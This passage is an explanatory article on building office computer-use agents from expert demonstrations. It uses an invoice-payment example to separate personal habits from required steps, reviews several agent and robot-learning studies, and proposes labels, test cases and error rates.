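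The platform identifies habits from repeated sequences in logs, and constraints from explicit prohibitions and requirements, which it checks against sources such as standards and procedures. If the company's payment policy requires a phone call when bank details change, the call is a constraint no matter how rarely it appears in the logs.

The platform measures how common a sequence is by its support:

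supp(s) = number of cases that contain s / total number of cases

The actions in s must occur in the right order, but other actions can come between them. Suppose the log covers four invoices.

| Invoice | Actions in order |
|---|---|
| 1 | Open order, open invoice, copy total, approve |
| 2 | Open order, open invoice, copy total, approve |
| 3 (new bank details) | Open order, open invoice, copy total, phone supplier, approve |
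| 4 | Open invoice, open order, copy total, copy total, approve |

"Copy total, approve" occurs in all four cases, so its support is 4/4 = 1. Each case counts only once, so the repeat within invoice 4 doesn't raise it. "Open order, approve" also has a support of 1, "open order, open invoice" has 3/4 = 0.75, and "phone supplier, approve" has 1/4 = 0.25. Copying the total to the leftover text file therefore scores as high as opening the purchase order, which the specialist needs to do, and phoning the supplier to check for fraud scores lowest.

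The platform also measures how much two sequences differ. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, then divides by the length of the longer one. Turning invoice 1 into invoice 3 takes one insertion, so the distance is 1/5 = 0.2. Turning invoice 1 into invoice 4 takes two changes, so the distance is 0.4. By this measure, opening the documents in a different order and copying the total twice is a bigger departure from routine than the fraud check.

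Comparing only similar cases helps. If the analyst groups invoices with new bank details separately, the phone call has a support of 1/1 = 1. But the analyst has to know beforehand that bank details matter, and one case is very little evidence.

The developers recognize that repetition proves little. They state that an observed habit "does not by itself establish competence or a mandatory requirement".

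Habits can still reach an agent, because the platform may use them when it builds skills. The developers expect reviewers to help separate personal habits from procedures that others should follow. In their sample, the platform had processed 818 candidate items for review, but people had finished verifying only 9 and another 331 were waiting, so a habit could easily get through at this stage.

### Higher scores, but no test of the habit category

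The developers evaluated the platform themselves, using material from 20 randomly chosen users in fields such as accounting, healthcare and mediation. They asked three versions of an agent 177 questions, and a language model scored the answers out of 100. The base model averaged 70.63. A version that could search the users' original material averaged 79.75, and one that used the platform's organized material and skills averaged 89.58.

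The last two versions drew on the same sources, so the gain of 9.83 points suggests that organizing the material helped. One of the seven scoring criteria was appropriate use of tools and skills, which favored the only version that had skills. Without that criterion, the gain was still about 9.3 points. A bigger weakness is that no people scored the answers; the developers leave human scoring to future work.

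The developers did not test the habit category on its own. They compared only complete versions of the agent, so the gain could have come from the constraints, the examples of past mistakes or clearer instructions. To measure the effect of the habit category, they would have to run the agent with and without it and count both the unnecessary steps the agent took and the necessary ones it missed.

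Habits may also have had little effect on the answers to many of the questions. One was whether a traffic accident during a detour to collect a child could count as a workplace injury, which an agent can answer well or badly without copying anyone's routine. Some users' material contained no record of behavior. The material for a practitioner who treats high blood pressure consisted of two medical guidelines and a list of data fields.

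The results do support interviews as a source. The user who mediates workplace injury disputes supplied only two interview files. The platform drew 167 items from them, and its agent scored 90.58 on that user's questions, slightly above the overall average.

### What remains for the interview

These systems can do much of the preparation for an interview. They can divide hours of recordings into tasks, suggest a goal for each part and find recurring sequences. An analyst would need a long time to do this by hand for 42.8 hours of work.

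The goals these systems suggest are hypotheses. None of the three evaluations counted how many habits a system kept or how many necessary steps it dropped. *KUPAS MASTER* stores a model's explanations as candidates, separately from observations and from what practitioners said. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026), which describes a system for inferring people's goals from everyday computer use, similarly cautions the model in its instructions that what is on the screen may not be what the user is doing or believes.

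Language models may need the least help from interviews in work like tutoring, where the conversation contains both the problem and the expert's response, and where the models' training data includes a great deal about good practice. They will need more help with arrangements specific to one workplace. A model could easily infer that the specialist checks invoices against orders, but it would be unlikely to infer that a colleague watches for yellow rows. More capable models will make better guesses, but they will still lack facts that nobody recorded.

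An interviewer can use the suggested goals to choose questions. For example, if the suggested goal of the text file is to preserve the invoice total, the interviewer can ask when the specialist last needed the copy. Asking for the specialist's own account before revealing the suggestion is better, because a busy person may agree to any sensible reason. If the specialist's account differs from the suggestion, the interviewer can ask about a day when the difference would have mattered.

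## Planning the demonstrations and checking what the agent learned

If the exchange rates arrive at 3 pm in every recording, the agent has no example of what a specialist does when the rates are early, and an interviewer may not think to ask. So before recording starts, the developer has to choose which cases to demonstrate.

### A procedure for collecting demonstrations

The procedure below combines work domain analysis, interviews and comparison between experts, with the invoice office as the example.

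1. State the task and what counts as success. The right supplier gets the right amount, the company converts foreign invoices at the day's rates, and the next colleague knows what to do. Criteria like these describe results, so they favor nobody's routine.
2. Choose the experts. Good candidates respond differently to different cases and consistently to similar ones. Some should come from another office, because people who learned from the same supervisor may share an unnecessary convention.
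3. Choose cases in which the goal and a suspected habit call for different actions, such as a day when the rates arrive at 1 pm.
4. Record the experts at their usual desks and in their usual software. The record should include events that screenshots miss, such as phone calls and the arrival of the rates.
5. Interview each expert on the same day, with the recording at hand.
6. Label each step according to whether the task requires it, and note the evidence and the date.
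7. Ask other experts to review the labels. It is better to ask what would go wrong if an agent followed a label than to ask whether they agree with it.
8. Train or prompt the agent with the labeled demonstrations.
9. Test the agent on new cases in which goal and habit diverge.

The developer can choose the cases by varying four facts independently. The invoice may be domestic or foreign, the bank details old or new, and the shared spreadsheet working or out of order, while the rates may arrive at 1, 3 or 4 pm. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 combinations. If every expert works through all of them, the timing of any step that depends on the rates will change with their arrival time, whatever the other facts are. The combinations can't show whether Ana's use of the text file is only a habit, because she copies the total into it in all 24. The developer has to use the interview and the software's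 error log to find that out.

An expert who sees new bank details in every second case will soon start watching for them. Each case should therefore mix one chosen invoice with about nine ordinary ones. A test copy of the software with a simulated clock would let the expert put an invoice on hold without waiting through the afternoon, although the simulated time might disturb a habit.

### Five labels

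A step is *required* if omitting it makes the result worse in every case, and *required under a condition* if omitting it matters only when a stated condition holds. It is *one of several acceptable ways* if the agent must do one of a list of steps but may choose which. A *preference* suits the expert and makes no difference to the result. An *obsolete* step once served the goal but no longer does because circumstances have changed.

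| Step | Label | What the agent should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the invoice with the purchase order | Required | Compare them every time |
| Confirming new bank details | Required under a condition | If the details change, confirm them by a route that a forger does not control |
| Phoning the number on file | One of several acceptable ways | Phone, or use the supplier's account on the secure website |
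| Holding an invoice until 3 pm | Required under a condition | Hold foreign invoices until the day's rates arrive, whatever the hour |
| Coloring a row yellow | One of several acceptable ways | Tell the colleague in a way that the colleague expects |
| Opening the purchase order first | Preference | Either order will do |
| Copying the total into a text file | Obsolete | Leave it out, because the new software does not lose entries |

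The phone call takes up two rows because the task requires the confirmation, but a call is only one way to get it. Labeling the call only "required" would leave an agent that cannot make phone calls unable to finish the task. Labeling it only "one of several acceptable ways" might lead an agent to treat the whole check as optional.

The label "obsolete" needs the most evidence, because applying it removes a step that somebody once had a reason to take. The analyst should name what has changed and check that it has changed everywhere the agent will work. If nobody can decide on a label, the step can stay for now, with a note of the question that would settle it. Chloe's practice of paying small suppliers first can't be labeled until the managers decide whether to adopt it as policy. If they do, it becomes a requirement, and otherwise it is a preference.

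An agent that reads instructions while it works can receive the right-hand column of the table nearly unchanged. Training an agent on the recordings takes more care. If a developer only cuts the copying out of Ana's recordings, the text file will still be open in later screenshots, and the agent could learn to rely on it. It is safer to have Ana record the case again without the file. For a conditional step, the training data need cases both with and without the condition. For acceptable alternatives, the developer should mark which one each recording shows, so the agent does not mix them up.

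### Which parts have evidence behind them

The interviews and the use of several experts have the best support, from the emergency-airway study and Chao and Salvendy's study of programmers. The identification problem provides a sound theoretical reason to vary the cases. The advice to interview on the same day has much less support, mainly from the small, inconclusive study of wildland firefighters.

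The five labels and the ways of using them in training are proposals. Nobody appears to have compared an agent trained on labeled demonstrations with one trained on ordinary recordings that cost the same. A company could make that comparison on one small job before paying for the full procedure.

### What ninety hours would buy

Suppose six experts each work through the 24 cases at 20 minutes per case, producing 144 recordings in 48 hours. Interviews take four hours per expert, or 24 in all, which is enough for each expert to have one two-hour critical decision interview and a dozen ten-minute conversations over replays. Reviewing the labels takes three hours per expert, or 18 in all. The total is 90 hours of expert time, in which the experts could instead make 270 recordings of routine work.

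The routine recordings would cover about 2,700 invoices, at about ten per recording. Bank details change on one invoice in 1,000, so the developer could expect 2.7 changes, with a 7% chance of seeing none. The planned cases contain 72 changes, 12 for each expert.

The comparison slightly favors the planned cases because it leaves out the time spent conducting interviews, analyzing the workplace and building the cases. If that work took 60 hours at the same hourly cost, the alternative would be 450 routine recordings, which would include an average of 4.5 changes of bank details.

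Robotics offers some evidence that varied demonstrations are worth paying for. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three training sets of equal size, drawn from a collection of more than a million robot demonstrations. Each resulting system then received the same further training on four jobs, such as pouring water and making a sandwich, and was scored from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.46 with a sample from every task in the collection, 0.36 with a sample limited to the most relevant tasks, and 0.33 with one limited to a few settings. The broad sample produced the highest score even though fewer of its recordings showed the skills that the four jobs needed (59% compared with 71%). The experiment did not include interviews, and office work may differ, but the result is a reason not to spend the whole budget on similar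 demonstrations.

Routine recordings are the better choice when the agent mainly lacks skill with the software, which is the reason Meta gave for recording its staff. They also make sense when mistakes do little harm and show up at once, or when ordinary work already varies a lot. The planned cases and interviews are more useful when an important step is rare, when nobody would notice for months that it had been skipped, or when the office is about to change its software or timetable. An agent that will take over all of accounts payable falls into this second group. A developer who is unsure could interview two specialists first and then record more of the situations they say matter.

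### Reasons written by a model

Some developers add reasons to their recordings without interviewing anyone. *CUA-Suite* (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is an open collection of expert demonstrations of about 10,000 tasks in 87 desktop programs. The experts designed the tasks themselves, from renaming a folder to running a simulation. The videos last 55 hours in total, or about 20 seconds per task. Each step has notes, averaging 497 words, that describe the screen, the reasoning behind the action, the action and its outcome.

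Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, wrote all four parts of these notes, rather than the experts. People labeled the buttons and other elements on the screen by hand, so "human-annotated" in the paper's title is accurate for those. Nayak and colleagues recognize that a raw recording shows what someone did but not why. Their notes add the model's explanation, but their description of the process does not mention asking the experts whether it was right. The model's guess is usually good enough for a menu click but much less reliable for a step like the text file.

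Nayak and colleagues tested two existing agents on 256 of the tasks. Each agent had to predict the next action from the task, the expert's last five actions and the current screen. The larger agent placed 37.7% of its clicks within 50 pixels of the expert's, and the smaller one 16.5%. A person who checked 576 of the larger agent's steps judged 57.6% of them correct. That agent chose the right kind of action 86% of the time but often aimed at the wrong place on the screen. Professional software was hard for both agents, but the results do not show whether the notes would help, because neither agent had trained on them. The distance measure also counts only clicks near the expert's as correct, so an agent that used an equally good menu would score lower.

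In *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use*, He, Jin and Liu (2025) trained an agent on reasons that a model had reconstructed from recorded human actions. Two people recorded 312 short tasks in one day. For each action, the researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the task, the earlier steps, the screenshot and the action itself, and asked it to recreate the thinking behind the action. They told it to write in the first person, as if thinking in real time, and to leave out hindsight. The result reads like the annotator's own account, although the annotator had not explained the actions. The same model then suggested nine alternative actions for every step. The researchers trained the agent on these alternatives as well as the human actions, but did not carry the alternatives out.

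The resulting agent, PC Agent-E, completed 36.0% of 141 Windows tasks, compared with 14.9% for the model it started from. Training on the human actions alone raised the completion rate by only 15% in relative terms, to roughly 17%, so most of the improvement came from Claude's alternatives. Both versions included reconstructed thoughts, so the comparison does not show whether the thoughts helped.

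The nine alternatives would dilute a habit such as copying a total into a text file, because a model is unlikely to suggest it. But they could also dilute a necessary step. If the specialist phones the supplier and all nine alternatives are to approve the invoice, the agent sees nine examples of the mistake for each example of the check. A developer could prevent this by removing alternatives that conflict with a step labeled "required" or "required under a condition".

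### Following the path or the goal

Agents can also use a demonstration without any training. *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Microsoft that strictly follows a single recording. A language model turns each recorded click or keystroke into a written instruction, such as to click the Start icon to open the Start menu. The agent carries out the instructions in order, and after each one a model compares the screen before and after to check that the action worked. If it did not, another part of the system tries to restore the earlier screen so that the agent can try again.

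The researchers tested their agent on 20 tasks drawn at random from the 130 that three leading agents had all failed in OSWorld, a set of 369 computer tasks. It completed 12 of the 20 (60%). Without the part that restores the earlier screen, it completed nine, and with the checks removed as well, it completed eight. Unlike the other agents, it had a demonstration of each task beforehand, so the result shows that it can repeat a procedure, but not what it would do if the task changed.

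Li, Hultquist and colleagues make a good case for copying steps that look like personal taste. A user may do all their shopping in Firefox because it stores their passwords, and an agent that switched to a more common browser could then fail to place an order on Amazon. By the labels above, using Firefox is required as long as the passwords are stored only there. Strict copying gives the right result here, but it keeps steps whether or not they are needed, so the agent would also maintain the text file. The check after each action would not prevent this, because it tests only for the immediate effect, which in this case is that the total appeared in the file.

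*UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent, describes an agent that treats a demonstration as a guide. A model divides the recording into subtasks, each with a goal, a list of actions without screen coordinates, and a condition the agent can check on the screen before moving on. If the recording differs from the live screen, the agent should go by the screen. To teach this, the developers trained it mostly on demonstrations that fitted the task, but also on some that fitted only partly and some that were irrelevant. They left minor actions out of the training demonstrations so that the agent could not succeed by copying.

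On 33 long office tasks, one demonstration raised the share of runs that met every condition from 17.2% to 35.4%. On 30 OSWorld tasks, the average score rose from 40.3 to 65.8 out of 100. In one example from game development, the agent without a demonstration attached a bullet to a single copy of a character instead of changing the template for all copies. The two operations look almost the same on screen, and the demonstration showed which one to use.

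The guidance lowered scores on four of the 30 OSWorld tasks, perhaps because the agent misapplied the demonstration or because the demonstration conflicted with what was on the screen. For the office tasks, the demonstrations were successful runs by a stronger agent on the same tasks. The developers have also collected human recordings of 45 related but different tasks. These would test whether an agent can apply a procedure to a new case, but the developers have not yet reported systematic results.

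Making subtasks checkable does not remove habits, because a habitual step can also have a checkable condition, such as "the total appears in the text file". But the Tencent application lets the user revise the subtasks before the agent runs, so a reviewer could delete an obsolete subtask or replace "wait until 3 pm" with "wait until the rates appear".

Agents now need less help with the software itself. The same report lists several agents that score above 75% on an updated version of OSWorld without a demonstration, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 83.4%. As this skill becomes common, demonstrations will be useful mainly for showing what a particular user or office requires.

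### Whether showing is better than telling

In *ALLOY*, Li, Ning and colleagues (2025) argue that people convey their intent more naturally by showing than by describing, because much of what they know about a procedure is tacit. Their system watches someone work in a web browser and draws a chart of the subtasks, which the person can edit. An agent then carries out each subtask. To reuse the chart for a similar job, the person describes the difference in a sentence or two.

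Twelve people aged 20 to 24 tried it. They posted about a trip on social media, planned a weekend away and gathered news on US visa rules. Each person did one job by demonstration, one by writing a prompt and one by building the chart by hand. The table shows how many were satisfied with the first attempt.

| Job | Demonstration | Written prompt | Chart built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
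| Weekend trip | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Visa news | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| All | 9 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

A difference between nine and seven out of twelve could easily be chance. The advantage over prompts also came entirely from the easiest job. On the two harder jobs, demonstration satisfied five people out of eight and prompting satisfied six. The ratings favor demonstration more clearly. For the harder jobs, people rated the overall experience 6.1 out of 7 with demonstration and 4.0 with prompts, and they found demonstration less demanding. Demonstration was apparently more pleasant, but the study does not show that it conveyed intent better.

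Li, Ning and colleagues concede that their system mainly captures how people act and leaves out much of the context that explains why. They suggest combining demonstrations, to show the actions, with language, to state goals and limits. This suits the invoice office, where the specialist would find it tedious to describe every click in the accounting software but could state in one sentence, "never use a number from the email", a limit that hours of recordings might not convey.

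### Demonstrators who do the same job differently

With six experts, the recordings will conflict. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) showed that conflicting demonstrations can make a robot perform much worse. They trained a robot arm to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. After 15 demonstrations from one skilled operator, who always tilted the pan forward, the robot succeeded 60% of the time. When four other people each added five demonstrations in their own style, success fell to 30% on average. Some of them had tilted the pan sideways, which also works, but in one failed run the robot moved both sideways and forward and lost the egg.

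The researchers' remedy was to measure how well each new action fits what the robot has already learned, and to tell the demonstrator at once. The compatibility of an action *a* in a situation *s* is

M = 1 − min[(π(s) − a)² / λ, 1] if novelty(s) < η, and M = 1 otherwise.

Here π(s) is the action the existing policy would take. Novelty is how much the actions predicted by five separately trained networks differ, and λ and η are thresholds the researchers set from examples. If λ is 0.4, a squared difference of 0.1 gives a compatibility of 0.75, and one of 0.4 or more gives zero. In a situation that is new to the robot, any action counts as compatible.

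New demonstrators first watched five examples of the original style. A light then showed green or red as they worked. If more than 5% of their actions scored zero, the system rejected the demonstration and showed them the three worst stretches next to similar moments from the original recordings. With this help, the same four people raised the robot's success rate to 85%. They had all done the unguided demonstrations first, so practice may account for part of the gain. In a simulated task with random assignment, the gain was much smaller, with success rates of 15.7% after guided demonstrations and 9.6% after unguided ones.

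The biggest assumption in Gandhi and colleagues' method, which they acknowledge, is that the first operator's preferences are the standard. If that person pours cereal before milk, the system will steer everyone else toward doing the same.

In the invoice office, this could turn one person's habits into everyone's. If the first recordings came from someone who rings the number in the supplier's email, Ben's call to the number on file would turn the light red. If Ben went first, calls to the number in the email would turn it red instead. The measure doesn't assess which call is safer, so the standard would depend on who was recruited first. The developer can avoid this by labeling the steps before measuring compatibility. Once reviewers agree that the order of the documents is a preference, the developer has a good reason to have everyone use the same order, since a small set of consistent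 recordings is easier to learn from. The label still records that the other order is acceptable.

Later work has moved toward judging demonstrations by their results. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how the robot's success would change if one demonstration counted slightly more in training:

Ψ(ξ) = dJ(π) / dε, at ε = 0

Here ξ is the demonstration, ε is the extra weight on it, and J(π) is the expected reward of the trained policy. To estimate how ε affects J(π), the researchers run the trained robot several times and score each run as a success (1) or a failure (−1). They calculate how much more likely each demonstration made the robot to act as it did in those runs. Demonstrations that encouraged the actions in successful runs rank high, whoever recorded them. On a standard set of simulated tasks, training on less than a third of the data, chosen this way, matched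 the best existing results.

This no longer privileges the first demonstrator, but it doesn't solve the problem of habits. The method ranks whole demonstrations, so Ana's would rank high even with the text file, as long as they taught the agent to pay invoices correctly. If no test run included a change of bank details, no demonstration would get credit for the phone call. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which includes a chapter on the method, says the scores may also be unreliable when there are few test runs. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) ranks demonstrations by how much they help a robot reproduce a small set of examples of the desired behavior, so the habits of whoever supplied those examples could again become the standard.

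To deal with operators' habits, Shi and colleagues kept differences in the route that the robot's hand takes, which they regard as useful strategies, and evened out differences in speed, which they regard as noise. The average score on their four tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain they got from using 2.5 times as much pre-training data. They acknowledge that the method would not suit table tennis, where speed matters. It would not suit the wait for the exchange rates either, so someone who knows the work has to decide which differences are noise.

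### Testing for kept habits and dropped steps

The test cases, like the recorded ones, should make goal and habit lead to different actions, but they must be new to the agent. In the invoice office, they could include the following:

- The rates arrive at 4 pm. The agent should hold foreign invoices until then.
- The text file does not exist. The agent should approve a correct invoice anyway.
- An email gives new bank details along with a new phone number. The agent should not use that number.
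- The supplier's phone line is dead. The agent should use the secure website or hand the case to a person.
- The purchase order takes ten minutes to load. An agent that regards the order of the documents as a preference can start with the invoice.

The scoring programs also need testing. *UI-Mate* ran its scoring programs on deliberately wrong results, such as wrong values and unwanted extra changes, to check that each was scored correctly. It also audited a set of scoring programs that had already passed a simpler check, and about 18% still did not match their instructions. For the invoice agent, the developer could score one run with the phone call deleted and another with the text file added. A program that checks only the final payment would pass both runs, so the scoring program also has to check the log of the agent's actions.

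The developer should count the two kinds of error separately:

wrongly dropped rate = required steps missed / occasions when a step was required

wrongly kept rate = unneeded steps taken / occasions when a step was not needed

In a hypothetical example, two agents each handle 40 test invoices. Half have new bank details, and the other half include near misses such as a new postal address. Half of the 40 require the agent to wait for the rates, and none requires the text file.

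| Step | Agent A missed it when required | Agent B missed it when required | Agent A took it when unneeded | Agent B took it when unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming bank details | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Waiting for the rates | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Copying the total | – | – | 12 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| All steps | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 17 of 80 (21%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |

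Each agent makes 18 errors in 120 decisions, so both are right 85% of the time. Agent B has dropped the text file altogether, but it fails to confirm 60% of the new bank details. With one $40,000 fraud a year, those failures would cost the company an average of $24,000 a year. Agent A would copy the total on about 3,000 of the year's 10,000 invoices, which wastes 100 minutes of machine time.

Agent A missed none of the 20 bank-detail cases, but by the earlier arithmetic for rare safeguards, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. About 300 cases without a miss would lower that limit to 1%, and the company can plant that many forged requests in a test system. The requests need to differ in wording, supplier and timing, because 300 copies of one email would show little more than a single copy.

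Running the same tests on the agent without any demonstrations helps show which faults it learned from them. If it already failed to confirm bank details, it did not pick up that fault from the specialists. If it copies totals only after seeing Ana's recordings, it learned the habit from her. When a test fails, the developer can check the label for that step. If the label is wrong, the developer can hold another interview; otherwise, the developer can add training cases or write a clearer instruction. Any change in the office, such as new software or a different hour for the rates, is a reason to check the labels and run the tests again.
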